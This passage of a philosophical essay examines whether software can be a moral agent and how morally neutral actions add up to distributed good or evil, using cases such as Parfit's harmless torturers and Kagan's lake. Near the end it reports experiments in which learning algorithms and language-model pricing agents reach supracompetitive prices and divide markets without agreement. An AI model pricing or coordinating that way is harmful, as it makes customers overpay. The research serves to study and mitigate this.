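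A more demanding test is whether the agent would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Semler uses a version of this test for moral responsibility, and adds that the agent must recognise moral reasons as moral. An ordinary mail filter fails the test because it blocks a message based on its sender and wording, and would block the same message even if somebody's life depended on its arrival.

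Language models are a less clear case. When a user tells a model that its advice would hurt someone, the model often changes the advice. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that one can only program it, but with a language model, persuasion and programming are hard to tell apart from the outside. Véliz could still say that the user's remark is just another input, and that a reason has to matter to the one who receives it.

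### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders think that only the fourth objection has real strength. They concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame software. The objector concludes that software is not a moral agent, since a moral agent is something we could in principle put on trial. Floridi and Sanders call this a "juridical fallacy" because it reduces all moral assessment to the question of who deserves praise or blame.

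They therefore distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for something morally good or evil if it is the source. To be *responsible*, it must be accountable and also have had the intentional states that make praise or blame appropriate. HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be accountable for the deaths it causes if it meets the conditions for agency, but not responsible for them.

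Some other philosophers use the two words in nearly the opposite way, so what it means to call an algorithm "accountable" depends on the writer. Brey, citing Gary Watson, treats accountability as a stronger kind of responsibility that depends on shared moral standards. Véliz takes it to mean being answerable to others.

Three examples support the distinction. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, but to the dog the search is a game, and it has no moral responsibility for the rescue. Parents tell a young child that hitting her brother was wrong long before they think of her as a responsible agent. Oedipus, in Greek legend, does everything he can to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but does both. He is the source of the evil but not responsible for it, and Floridi and Sanders define the tragic as the tension between these two facts.

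Véliz rejects the distinction. She argues that morality is about evaluation, so identifying someone as a moral agent already means regarding them as a proper target of praise or blame. This seems too strong, at least for single actions. In Semler's example, a man who is coerced into stealing a coworker's dog has done something wrong but is not to blame. Semler infers that some agents could be capable of acting wrongly but never of being responsible for it, and calls them *deontic moral agents*. Examples include older children and Lennie in the novel *Of Mice and Men*, a man with a cognitive impairment who kills without meaning to and has some idea that he has done wrong. *Responsible moral agents* also respond to moral reasons and understand why their actions matter.

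Semler agrees with Floridi and Sanders that a moral agent need not be a responsible one, but doubts that Oedipus is a good example, since Oedipus presumably had the capacity for responsibility and only lacked a crucial piece of knowledge. Oedipus's case shows that an action can be evil without being blameworthy, but it takes a further argument to show that something could be a moral agent without ever being capable of responsibility.

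The rescue dog is a harder case. Semler holds that a deontic moral agent must act from mental states such as beliefs and intentions, and must have moral concepts such as right and wrong. A toddler who shares his toys only so that others will play with him does not qualify, and neither does a lion that kills a gazelle. The dog presumably has beliefs and desires, but it does not understand that saving a life is right. We can say that the rescue was good and that the dog brought it about, but it would be odd to say seriously that the dog did its duty.

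Accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense therefore covers both doing wrong and merely causing something bad. The child who hits her brother can do wrong, while the dog and a mail filter can only cause good or bad results. Floridi and Sanders might answer that they never claimed more than this for software. If so, their examples of children and Oedipus make software seem to have a standing it lacks, because both examples involve someone who can understand a moral rule or will one day be able to.

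### Whether a moral agent must feel

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that each of the usual requirements for moral agency presupposes consciousness, so a machine could be a moral agent only if it could be conscious. Véliz defends a similar view about sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Véliz's argument uses the zombie, an imaginary creature from the philosophy of mind that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. A "moral zombie" would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise without feeling anything.

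Véliz argues that a creature that feels nothing could not act for moral reasons. If a woman asks it to stop treading on her foot because it hurts, it will move, but it has never felt pain and so does not understand her reason. Similarly, if a robot offers to carry someone's shopping, the person's aching arms do not matter to it, and what looks like its reason for helping is only an instruction. The "values" of such a creature are items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

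In practice, programmers have to give software a substitute for moral understanding, such as a rule against making people cry. But a nurse is right to vaccinate a child even if the child cries. Programmers can add an exception for vaccinations, and more exceptions as other cases turn up, but Véliz thinks the software will still be following a substitute for morality.

It is not clear that feeling is what is missing. Véliz allows that people can sympathise with pains they have never had, such as those of childbirth, as long as they know something of pleasure and pain. But many wrongs involve no pain. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary and is never found out may cause no suffering. Seeing why this is wrong requires understanding privacy and friendship, and it is hard to see how knowing what physical pain feels like would provide that understanding. The example of psychopaths suggests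 that feeling pain is not enough either. Véliz accepts this, claiming only that sentience is necessary.

Semler argues that an artificial agent could in principle be a moral agent without being conscious, although it could not play every role that people play in a moral community. Semler thinks existing AI systems fall short of moral agency because they lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence.

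Floridi and Sanders had already used zombies to argue the opposite. They wrote that, for a consequentialist, people described as zombies without feelings or intentions would still be moral agents, because they would still be sources of more or less welfare. Véliz grants that zombies could do a great deal of good and harm, which is all Floridi and Sanders require of a moral agent. The thought experiment cannot settle the disagreement, because each side judges the zombie by the definition of a moral agent it started with.

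### What it would mean to censure software

If software can be evil without deserving blame, people need a way to correct it without blaming it. Floridi and Sanders propose three steps, modelled on what societies do to people. Mild social censure becomes monitoring and modification, which is ordinary maintenance. Isolation becomes moving the program to a disconnected part of the network. Capital punishment becomes deletion without a backup. Floridi and Sanders note that antivirus programs already offer similar options for an infected file: repair, quarantine or deletion.

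They also compare software with the professionals who write it. The Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code of ethics has 16 rules for ethical behaviour, and they think all but one make sense for artificial agents. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding of computing, and they are not sure it is reasonable to expect this of human engineers either.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, find the comparison with punishment misleading. They study government offices, which depend on officials who respond lastingly to rewards and penalties because they care about their pay, rank and liberty. Engineers can design software to respond to incentives, but the operator or a hacker can just as easily remove the response. Deleting such a program teaches it nothing and does not deter others. Schmitz and Bryson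 call these measures take-downs and see little value in describing "fly swatting as attribution of responsibility", or flies as moral agents.

This is slightly unfair, because Floridi and Sanders do not attribute responsibility to software and say openly that re-engineering it is not punishment. They compare it to raising the banks of a river to prevent a flood. But this comparison weakens their case, because we can correct a river even though it is not a moral agent by anyone's definition. MENACE's operator also corrects it after every defeat. Being able to usefully "censure" software is therefore no reason to think it is a moral agent.

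### Moral factors

Brey keeps the traditional conception of a moral agent as someone who can reason about right and wrong, is expected by others to behave morally, and is responsible for what they do. He calls anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or influences moral behaviour a *moral factor*, whether or not it is a moral agent. Moral factors include human agents, speed bumps, surveillance cameras, rules and organisations.

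A moral factor is positive or negative depending on whether it helps to uphold a given moral principle, and intentional or accidental depending on whether anyone meant it to have that effect. If the principle is safe driving, a speed bump is positive and intentional. A pothole that makes drivers slow down is positive but accidental, and oil that someone deliberately spilled on the road is negative and intentional. A navigation app that sends heavy traffic past a school without anyone having planned it would be negative and accidental.

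Brey judges a concept by whether it draws attention to something important without hiding something else that matters. Calling artefacts moral agents highlights how much they shape what people do, but it hides the fact that we can reason with people and hold them to account. He argues mostly against writers who extend moral agency to everyday objects such as speed bumps, and discusses Floridi and Sanders only briefly near the end. There he objects to their dropping responsibility from the definition of moral agency, because the tradition has tied the two so closely together. He suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for software that can deliberate about moral questions but cannot be responsible.

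An appeal to tradition will not persuade people who set out to revise it. Brey's own standard of usefulness gives him a better argument, but it also supports Floridi and Sanders to some extent. "Moral factor" puts a learning program in the same category as a pothole. Unlike a pothole, the program can change how it behaves after its makers have finished with it, so someone needs to keep watching it. Floridi and Sanders's criteria capture this difference. But the term "adaptive moral factor" would also capture it, so nothing would be lost by giving up the word "agent".

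### A dispute about a word?

Much of this disagreement seems to be about definitions. Semler quotes a 2020 review by Behdadi and Munthe, who suspected that participants were using many different concepts of moral agency and were "much less in conflict than debaters assume". Schmitz and Bryson concede that their own quarrel with Floridi and Sanders is a matter of definition. They say the two views have compatible implications, since both let people oversee and steer artificial agents.

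| Author | What a moral agent needs | What existing software is | What to do about the harm it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Agency and the capacity to cause good or evil | Sometimes a moral agent, accountable but not responsible | Modify, isolate or delete it |
| Brey | Moral reasoning, others' expectation of moral behaviour, and responsibility | A moral factor | Redesign the network and assign responsibility to people |
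| Véliz | Sentience, among other things | A tool | Hold its designers, users and supervisors responsible |
| Schmitz and Bryson | Lasting responsiveness to penalties and the ability to negotiate rules | Part of an institution's infrastructure | Keep clear lines of human accountability |
| Semler | Mental states and moral concepts, with more for responsibility | Not a moral agent | Limit its use in moral decisions |

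When a mail filter exceeds its tolerance, everyone listed in the table would have it fixed. To find a difference between them that is about more than words, we need a case in which they would act differently.

Suppose a benefits office is considering replacing its clerks with software. The clerks wrongly refuse 3% of claims, the software would wrongly refuse 1.5%, and the tolerance is 2%. By Floridi and Sanders's threshold function, only the software counts as good. They do not say that the office should therefore switch, but their definition gives no reason against it. Semler thinks that handing moral decisions to an AI system is wrong even when its outputs are accurate and reliable, because doing so turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. Schmitz and Bryson would want to know whether officials could check the refusals and answer for them. These disagreements concern how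 to run the office, and they would remain even if everyone stopped using the term "moral agent".

Floridi and Sanders also consider the objection that their wider definition of a moral agent may bring no real advantage. They answer that it lets us stop insisting on finding a responsible individual. Large teams write most software, often from ready-made parts of uncertain origin, and programs may interact in ways nobody could foresee. Sometimes no human being may be the source of the harm, and it is better to say so than to pick a scapegoat.

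Véliz fears that this will let the people who design, commission and supervise algorithms avoid responsibility and encourage them to be reckless. Schmitz and Bryson call the result an "ethics sink", in which a mistaken belief that some system is a moral agent hides the fact that no person has taken responsibility. They add that choosing how to describe AI systems can itself be a moral act. These are predictions about how people will react to the term "moral agent", and neither paper tests whether people who think of software as a moral agent blame its makers less. Floridi's later proposal of faultless responsibility, which makes everyone in a network responsible by default, suggests that he did not want the makers to escape responsibility.

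For existing software, then, the argument over the term "moral agent" is largely about a word, but the arguments over delegation and blame are not. The choice of word also affects what it could mean for such an agent to have duties. Floridi and Sanders hold that we can reasonably promote good behaviour in something that is accountable but not responsible. For the mail filter, this means that its makers keep its error rate below 2%. The filter does not need to understand the standard or even contain a record of it. A great many things can have duties if a duty requires no more than this. But if having a duty means being able to recognise it and act on it, something could meet the criterion for moral agency without having any duties.

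## How morally neutral actions add up to good or evil

Floridi's theory of distributed morality is about good and evil that several agents bring about together. He introduces it by comparison with what logicians call distributed knowledge. For example, Alice knows only that the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and Bob knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither of them knows that Jill has taken it, but this follows from their combined knowledge.

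In *Distributed Morality*, Floridi treats the pair as a third agent that knows Q, as long as we describe it at a level of abstraction that does not record Alice and Bob separately. The pair also acts through what Alice and Bob each do, and Floridi thinks its action can be good or evil even if everything they do is morally neutral. In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), he calls a good or evil action that arises from interactions that are each neutral a *distributed moral action*.

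This definition leaves out many familiar group actions. If ten employees each steal £100 from a till, the firm loses £1,000, but each theft is wrong on its own. Floridi reserves the term for cases that we cannot reduce to individual human actions that are themselves good or evil.

The comparison with knowledge suits some cases better than others. Neither Alice nor Bob knows any part of Q alone, and nobody can conclude anything about Jill until their two pieces of information are combined. If Alice and Bob each had £5 towards a £10 taxi fare, they could also do together what neither could do alone, but each would already have half the money. Many of the cases philosophers discuss are more like the taxi fare than the missing car.

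### Three moral theories and two thresholds

Floridi's model sorts every action as good, evil or neutral. Moral theories disagree about how many actions are neutral. A Kantian deontologist counts good actions done out of self-interest as neutral, because they have no moral worth. For example, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep her customers does nothing wrong, but she earns no moral credit. An intentionalist, who judges actions by what the agent meant, counts both good and evil actions as neutral if they were unintended. Floridi sums up this attitude as "great, but was not meant" and "sad, but was not meant".

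For a consequentialist, hardly any action is morally neutral, because every action has consequences and consequences nearly always have some value. Taken strictly, this view makes even how someone scratches her head or opens a car door a moral matter.

Floridi finds that too implausible to accept, so he adds two thresholds to the model, one between neutral and good and one between neutral and evil. An action becomes good or evil only if its effects are large enough to cross one of them. He does not say how large, and he admits that setting the level is a serious difficulty for consequentialists, but he thinks he can explain distributed morality without solving it. With the thresholds in place, most actions are neutral and tend to stay neutral, whichever of the three theories one holds. Floridi calls this *moral inertia*.

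In this model, an action can be neutral in three ways. It may have no moral value at all, like choosing a blue pen over a black one. It may have some value but too little to cross a threshold, like giving a penny to charity. Or its effects may cancel out those of another action, as when one driver turns into a quiet lane just as another decides to avoid it. The kind of neutrality matters because many actions of small moral value can add up to a large one, but actions with no moral value add up to none, however many there are.

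### Judging by the receiver

Even in a network made up only of people, motives would help little in judging the result, because intentions do not combine as actions do. Suppose Alice puts her bag down by the office door to free her hands, and Bob switches off the hall light to save electricity. A colleague then trips over the bag in the dark. It does not follow from Alice's and Bob's intentions that either of them, or the two together, meant anyone to fall. Floridi argues that philosophers who evaluate only intentional actions will overlook events like this one.

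This gives Floridi a second reason to evaluate from the receiver's side, besides the fact that some networks may lack minds. Who should answer for the fall and whether this kind of evaluation leaves room for duties that belong to a particular agent are separate questions.

To show that such an evaluation is possible, Floridi imagines a machine with four states. Three kinds of action can change its state, much as coins and buttons change the state of a vending machine. He stipulates that one state is evil, two are neutral and one is good. Someone who sees only the states can tell whether things have improved, without knowing who acted or why. Floridi compares the choice of approach to choosing whether to judge the cook, the cooking or the finished dish.

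Potentially evil actions and small good ones can both have no effect. Floridi thinks some forms of charity are like this. His example of a potentially evil action is a driver who speeds on a motorway and hurts nobody, because the road and the other drivers leave room for mistakes. He calls such an environment fault-tolerant, but he still calls the driver irresponsible for relying on everyone else to make up for the fault. Nobody was worse off, so this criticism must rest on the risk the driver took. Floridi therefore seems to accept that an action can be open to moral criticism even when it has no actual effect.

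### A bank card and a lake

Floridi's most detailed example of distributed good is a set of credit cards that the Co-operative Bank offered in the UK. Each card supported a charity such as Oxfam, Greenpeace or Amnesty International. The bank gave the charity £15 for each new account, and £2.50 more if the customer used it within six months. It also gave 25p for every £100 that customers spent on the card or transferred to it, so a £40 grocery bill would raise 10p. Between 1994 and 2007, the Oxfam cards raised £3 million. Raising that much from purchases alone would have taken £1.2 billion of spending.

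The 10p is a plausible example of a negligible good, but the £15 is a less plausible one. Someone who puts £15 in a collecting tin has done a small good deed, and it is hard to see why the same sum should count for nothing when it comes through a bank. In either case, the £3 million is the sum of the donations, as the taxi fare was the sum of two £5 notes. The scheme also depended on the bank's decision to give money away, which was hardly morally neutral. Floridi says he chose examples with benefits that are easy to measure in money for the sake of simplicity, but as a result the examples do not resemble his comparison with knowledge.

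Floridi cites the tragedy of the commons as an example of distributed evil: people ruin a shared resource through individually reasonable use. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. As long as each villager keeps to a fixed quota, the fish reproduce and the village can keep fishing indefinitely. One extra fish would make no difference, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the fish population crashes and everyone suffers.

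In an invented example, 50 villagers each have a quota of 20 fish, 1,000 in all, and the lake can recover from a catch of up to 1,030. If 30 villagers each take one extra fish, the lake recovers. If 31 do, the fish population crashes, and any one of them could have prevented it by keeping to the quota. If all 50 do, the catch is 1,050, and each can truthfully say that the population would have crashed even if she had kept to hers.

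Unlike in the bank card example, the harm in the lake example does not increase with each extra fish caught. The first 30 extra fish do no damage, so the crash is not the sum of 50 smaller ones. This makes the lake a better example for Floridi, although anyone who understands the lake can foresee the crash.

### Aggregation, fragmentation and infraethics

Floridi wants societies to manage these effects with two kinds of policy. *Aggregation* brings small good actions together until they make a difference, as the bank card did. *Fragmentation* keeps small bad actions apart so that they never cross the threshold. For example, a navigation app could spread traffic over ten streets when it would be too much for one.

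Fragmentation works only if each place can absorb its share. Kagan describes a factory with a chimney so tall that the wind scatters its poison over a huge area, and nobody breathes in more than one molecule of it. If thousands of factories do the same, many people inhale enough to become ill. Each owner has fragmented the pollution without reducing it. A sensible policy would have to limit the total amount that reaches each person, not just the amount each factory contributes.

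Both policies need support from laws, incentives and what Floridi calls *infraethics*, by analogy with infrastructure. An infraethics is a society's framework of expectations, attitudes and practices that make it easier to act well, such as trust, privacy, transparency and openness. He compares it to water pipes, which improve the flow of water but not its quality, though even clean water is wasted if the pipes leak. A society of Nazi fanatics could have high levels of trust and transparency and still be just as evil.

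Floridi also uses the term for practical systems that combine many such aids, such as bike-sharing, which depends on docking stations, smart cards, satellite tracking and links to public transport. No single component would achieve much, and if only a few people rode the bikes, the environmental benefit would be close to zero.

In 2012, Floridi described these aids to morality as neutral in themselves, but in *Infraethics* (2017) he calls them "not-yet-ethical" and denies that they are simply neutral. Almost any tool can serve both good and bad purposes, but its design usually favours some of them. An airline's blunt butter knife could injure someone, and a soldier could cut bread with a bayonet, but neither was designed for that. He adds that even angels would need an infraethics to coordinate their good deeds, such as pushing a car that will not start.

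The later view is more convincing, but it makes distributed moral actions harder to find, because if a network's design already leans towards good or evil, the result does not come from neutral parts alone. An app that can send a thousand cars down a residential lane in ten minutes may have a design that favours harm, even if each driver's turn is trivial.

### Dividing the total among individuals

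One way to deny that neutral actions add up to good or evil is to divide the result among the people who produced it. Narveson (2002), in *Collective Responsibility*, argues that only individuals can literally bear responsibility, and that each should be credited or blamed in proportion to their contribution. Floridi agrees that many cases of collective responsibility may reduce to individual actions, but says those are not the cases he has in mind.

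The bank card does reduce in this way, since a customer who raised £22.50 contributed £22.50 of the £3 million. The lake is more difficult, because assigning each of the 50 villagers a fiftieth of the crash does not show what any of them could have changed. Kagan gives an example, drawn from Parfit, of how misleading such shares can be. Five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each counts five lives as her share, each seems to have a good reason to stay, even if she could leave and save one other person. But if one of them did so, 26 people would live instead of 25.

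A contribution that would do no harm by itself is not necessarily neutral. Suppose two people agree to poison a third, and each puts half a lethal dose in the victim's cup. Either half alone would be harmless, but nobody would call their actions neutral, because each of them knows about the other half. Whether a contribution is neutral must therefore depend partly on what the contributor knows, or could find out, about what everyone else is doing.

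### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit invented a case in which a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch on his own victim's instrument a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, in the passage that the New Statesman quotes, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's instrument. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

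If each tiny increase in pain falls below the threshold for evil, each of these "Harmless Torturers" has acted neutrally, and a thousand neutral actions have produced something terrible, which seems to fit Floridi's definition perfectly. But it is very hard to believe that the torturers did nothing wrong by pressing their buttons, since they knew what the buttons were for.

One of Parfit's two explanations, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is that a pain can become slightly worse without the sufferer being able to notice, because she may mind it very slightly more. On this view, each torturer adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand victims, which amounts to one whole severe pain. Floridi's threshold would apply to each thousandth before they were added together, so it would exclude them all.

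Parfit's other explanation works even if imperceptible harms are not real harms. He imagines a thousand wounded men in a desert and a thousand other people who each have a pint of water. These people can pour their pints into a cart, and each man will get an equal share. One pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice. Parfit thinks that each person should still pour in her pint, because together they will greatly relieve the men's thirst. His proposed principle applies only when each member of the group knows these facts and believes that enough of the others will act.

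The torturers meet this condition because they know what they are doing together, so Parfit can say that each acts wrongly without identifying a separate harm that each caused. In the case of the dark hall, his principle doesn't apply to Alice if she has no idea that Bob is about to switch off the light.

### Expected harm

Kagan thinks consequentialists can condemn most such contributions one at a time. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering 1,000 units of harm has an expected harm of one unit, so it is not neutral even though it will probably do nothing.

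Kagan's main example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a factory farm. Suppose the butcher orders 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. The shopper then has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of the purchase is one more chicken ordered. The size of the batch does not matter, because a larger batch lowers the chance and increases the effect in the same proportion.

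The same reasoning applies to the lake. Suppose a villager thinks that any number of the other 49, from 0 to 49, is equally likely to take an extra fish. There is a 1 in 50 chance that exactly 30 of them will, in which case her extra fish would cause the crash. If the crash would deprive the village of 1,000 meals, the expected loss from her extra fish is 20 meals. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm (2021)*, a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, uses the name "Rounding to Zero Fallacy" for treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all. We risk the same mistake if we apply Floridi's thresholds to each action's most likely effect.

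Kagan argues that this reasoning also applies to the torturers, because there cannot be a case in which no button has even a small chance of making a noticeable difference. If a victim were asked at every setting whether he is in pain, he would answer no at zero and yes at 1,000. But if no two neighbouring settings felt different, he would have to give the same answer at every setting. So at least one turn of the switch must make a difference he can feel, and each torturer risks being the one who makes it.

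In 2011, Julia Nefsky objected that this argument dismisses the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does, and philosophers still disagree about why. Hedden's argument in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* does not depend on the victim's answers. If each setting were *exactly* as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which is false. Some turn must therefore change the pain, even if the victim cannot tell which. This is more persuasive than Kagan's version, because two pains can differ slightly even if the sufferer cannot tell them apart, just as two shades of blue can look the same. Hedden allows that some outcomes may be too different in kind to rank as better, worse or exactly equal, so not every collective problem needs a trigger.

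### Buffers and foregone conclusions

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) argues that Kagan's arithmetic often uses the wrong probability. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one extra shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the 18,001st. Given Richard's sales history, the chance is far smaller. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as surplus meat that goes into dog food, and that one person's purchase therefore has an expected effect close to zero.

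Hedden answers that buffers move the thresholds further apart but do not remove them. A shopper who knows only that buffers exist does not know where the thresholds are, and even industry experts could not work them out for the world's chicken trade. Small losses can also influence whether farmers invest in later years. And if a chicken suffers a hundred times more than a shopper gains by eating it, an expected effect of one hundredth of a chicken is enough to cancel out the gain.

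They disagree about how much people know about markets, but both accept that the expected effect depends on the evidence. Kagan accepts this too, and says that a shopper with reliable proof that her purchase would change nothing would do no expected harm. Budolfson thinks many such purchases are still wrong and that expected consequences cannot explain why.

This could happen in the lake example. Suppose every villager knows for certain that the other 49 will each take an extra fish. The population will then crash whatever any one of them does, so the expected harm from each extra fish is zero. All 50 villagers can do this calculation correctly and still ruin the lake. Expected value gives no grounds for condemning any of them, although together they could easily have avoided the disaster.

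Parfit would say that the villagers act wrongly because they belong to a group that together causes harm. In one of his examples, one person poisons a victim and another kills him before the poison takes effect. The victim would have lived only if both had acted differently, so they harm him together. Parfit defines the group that causes a harm as the smallest group that would have prevented it if all its members had acted differently. In the lake case, any 20 of the 50 villagers could have prevented the harm together, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit acknowledges that cases like this need a further principle.

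Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, suggests that an action can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. Someone who adds a pint to the cart helps relieve the men's thirst, even if they would feel the same without that pint. Nefsky thinks this kind of help is essential and that belonging to the group is not enough. If solidarity were all that mattered, a person could hold up a banner instead of giving water. Her suggestion makes sense while the cart still needs water, but it is less clear how catching an extra fish can help cause a crash that is already certain.

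### Combinations nobody could foresee

A doctor prescribes one drug for a patient's cough, and a dentist prescribes another for her toothache. Each drug is safe by itself, but together they stop her heart. Nobody has seen this interaction before, and nothing known about either drug suggests it. Neither prescription contains half of the harm, just as neither Alice nor Bob knew half of Q. The doctor and the dentist don't know that they are acting together, so Parfit's principle about groups does not apply to them.

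The expected-value argument does not apply either, for a reason Nefsky gives in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. A short drive slightly disturbs the atmosphere, which can change the weather unpredictably (the "butterfly effect"). The drive might cause a storm, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out. If there is no more reason to expect a combination of drugs to hurt the patient than to help her, its unknown effects cancel out too.

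This is the strongest kind of case for Floridi, but it requires him to judge the parts and the whole by different standards. The patient would have lived if either person had prescribed something else, so judged by its actual effect, each prescription was disastrous, not neutral. Floridi can call the prescriptions neutral only if he judges them by what anyone could have expected of them, while he judges the combination by what it did. This is consistent, since the patient's death is bad whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. But he does not say that he is using two standards, and his phrase "in themselves" neutral could equally describe the two half-doses of poison.

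| Case | How the contributions combine | Is each contribution neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with a charity card | By simple addition | Only if a few pence count as nothing |
| The harmless torturers | By addition, or with triggers along the way | No, since each knowingly adds to the torture |
| An extra fish, when nobody knows what others will do | The lake crashes past a certain point | No, since each fish carries expected harm |
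| An extra fish, when the crash is already certain | The lake crashes past a certain point | Yes by expected value, no according to Parfit |
| Two drugs with an unknown interaction | Neither does harm without the other | Yes, until someone has reason to suspect the danger |

All five cases can fit Floridi's definition if "neutral" includes effects too small to matter on their own. In that sense, his claim is true but unsurprising, because everyone knows that small effects can add up to large ones. The drug example best supports the more striking claim that good or evil can come from actions with no moral value at all.

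Neutral contributions may not stay neutral for long. Once a hospital has recorded a death from two drugs interacting, the next doctor who prescribes them together without checking takes a serious risk with a patient's life. Doctors also know that drugs can interact badly, which gives them a reason to check before anyone has identified a particular danger. The same is true of anyone who connects systems that have a history of going wrong together. People in that position cannot call their contributions neutral just because they did not foresee the exact harm.

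## Three human–AI systems tested against the definition

The two drugs with an unknown interaction fit Floridi's definition of a distributed moral action well, but anyone inventing an example can make it fit. Real systems are harder to classify because their members know different amounts and some of them make mistakes. We can put four questions to each one:

1. Who are its members?
2. Was each member's own action morally neutral?
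3. Did the interaction between them produce the result?
4. Is there a level of abstraction at which the whole is interactive, autonomous and adaptable?

The last question affects whether the network could have duties, but it is not part of the definition, since a network might do harm without being an agent. The definition also requires the result to be good or evil, which is easy to take for granted.

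### Pricing software

Two shops that agree to keep their prices up have formed a cartel, and each has done wrong by agreeing. Economists have asked whether pricing software could reach the same prices without an agreement. They call prices "supracompetitive" when they are higher than competition would normally allow. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for cases in which learning algorithms produce such prices although no human explicitly designed them to collude.

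In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let programs compete in a simulated market where a few sellers repeatedly set prices. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for each possible action in each situation. They usually took the action with the best score, sometimes tried another, and adjusted the scores based on the results. MENACE learned in much the same way, using beads instead of scores.

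The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. They kept prices high by punishing undercutting. After one seller undercut the others, prices stayed low for a limited time and then gradually rose again. Calvano and colleagues found the same thing when they varied the number of sellers, gave them unequal costs or demand, and added several kinds of uncertainty.

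Simple arithmetic shows why this pattern pays. Suppose two bakeries sell the same loaf, which costs £1 to make. Each day 100 customers go to whichever bakery is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. When both charge £2, each earns £50 a day. If the first bakery cuts its price to £1.90, it gets all the customers and earns £90 that day. But if the second then drops to £1.10 for five days and the first has to match it, each earns only £5 a day. Over the six days the first bakery makes £115, when it could have made £300 by leaving its price alone. If the second had never reacted, the first would have made £540.

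The £2 price therefore lasts only because each bakery responds to the other, so their interaction produces the result. Each step looks harmless by itself. Charging £2 for a loaf is an ordinary business decision, and the "punishment" is a discount that customers would welcome. This case is more like the two drugs than the charity credit card, because neither bakery's pricing would do half of the harm on its own.

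It is less obvious whether the result is evil. The customers pay £200 a day for bread that would cost them £110 at the lower price, but the bakeries' owners gain what the customers lose. Floridi leaves open which states of a system count as good or evil, and regards this as an advantage of his approach. To call the result evil, someone therefore has to judge that the customers' loss matters more than the owners' gain. People who think cartels are wrong because of what customers pay have good reason to make that judgment here, since the customers pay the same whether or not anybody made an agreement.

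Agents based on language models also reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had such agents set prices in markets with few sellers. In the paper's August 2026 revision, they report that the agents quickly reached supracompetitive prices and profits on their own, and that the results extend to auctions. They also found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the agents' instructions substantially affected how high prices went, and that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

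The finding about phrases complicates the question of neutrality. A manager who chose a price-raising phrase by chance, before anyone had studied the matter, did nothing wrong. His moral position would be different if he knew about the experiments, tried a dozen phrases and kept the most profitable one, even if the final instruction were identical. The concern about price wars does not by itself show collusion, since a shopkeeper can leave her prices alone for fear of starting a price war without joining a cartel.

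Agents can also avoid competing without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms choose how much of several goods to produce, and the total supply determines the prices. The language-model agents running the firms divided the market between them. It is ordinary for a firm to stop making hats and concentrate on umbrellas, but if its only rival does the opposite, buyers of each product are left with one seller.

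All these experiments took place in artificial markets, so no real customer overpaid. They show that software can produce high prices without an agreement, but not how often this happens in shops. A real case would also include the firms, the staff who write the instructions, the company that sells the software, and the customers whose purchases the software learns from. Some of them might know what the software tends to do.

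The two bakeries' programs can even count as a single agent. Suppose an observer records only the price of bread and the bakeries' combined takings. At that level, the pair is interactive because it reacts to changes in demand, autonomous because it moves its prices without any visible instruction, and adaptable because it changes how it reacts while the programs are still learning. It behaves much like a monopolist. But the bakeries are rivals, and each would take all the other's customers if it could. The pair has no goal of its own, so it would fail Figà-Talamanca's test of functional unity.

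### Wikipedia's editing bots

Floridi mentions Wikipedia's bots as an example of a system that combines people and software. People write the bots, approve them and can switch them off, but the bots edit articles without human approval for each edit. In 2014 they made about 15% of all edits. Floridi considers it clear that responsibility for the bots' mistakes is a matter of distributed actions, and leaves the details for another article.

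Floridi also co-authored *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017), a study of how the bots affect one another. It analysed every edit in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the article. Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted another bot 105 times on average, while the average for humans was 3. Bots averaged 185 reverts on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years.

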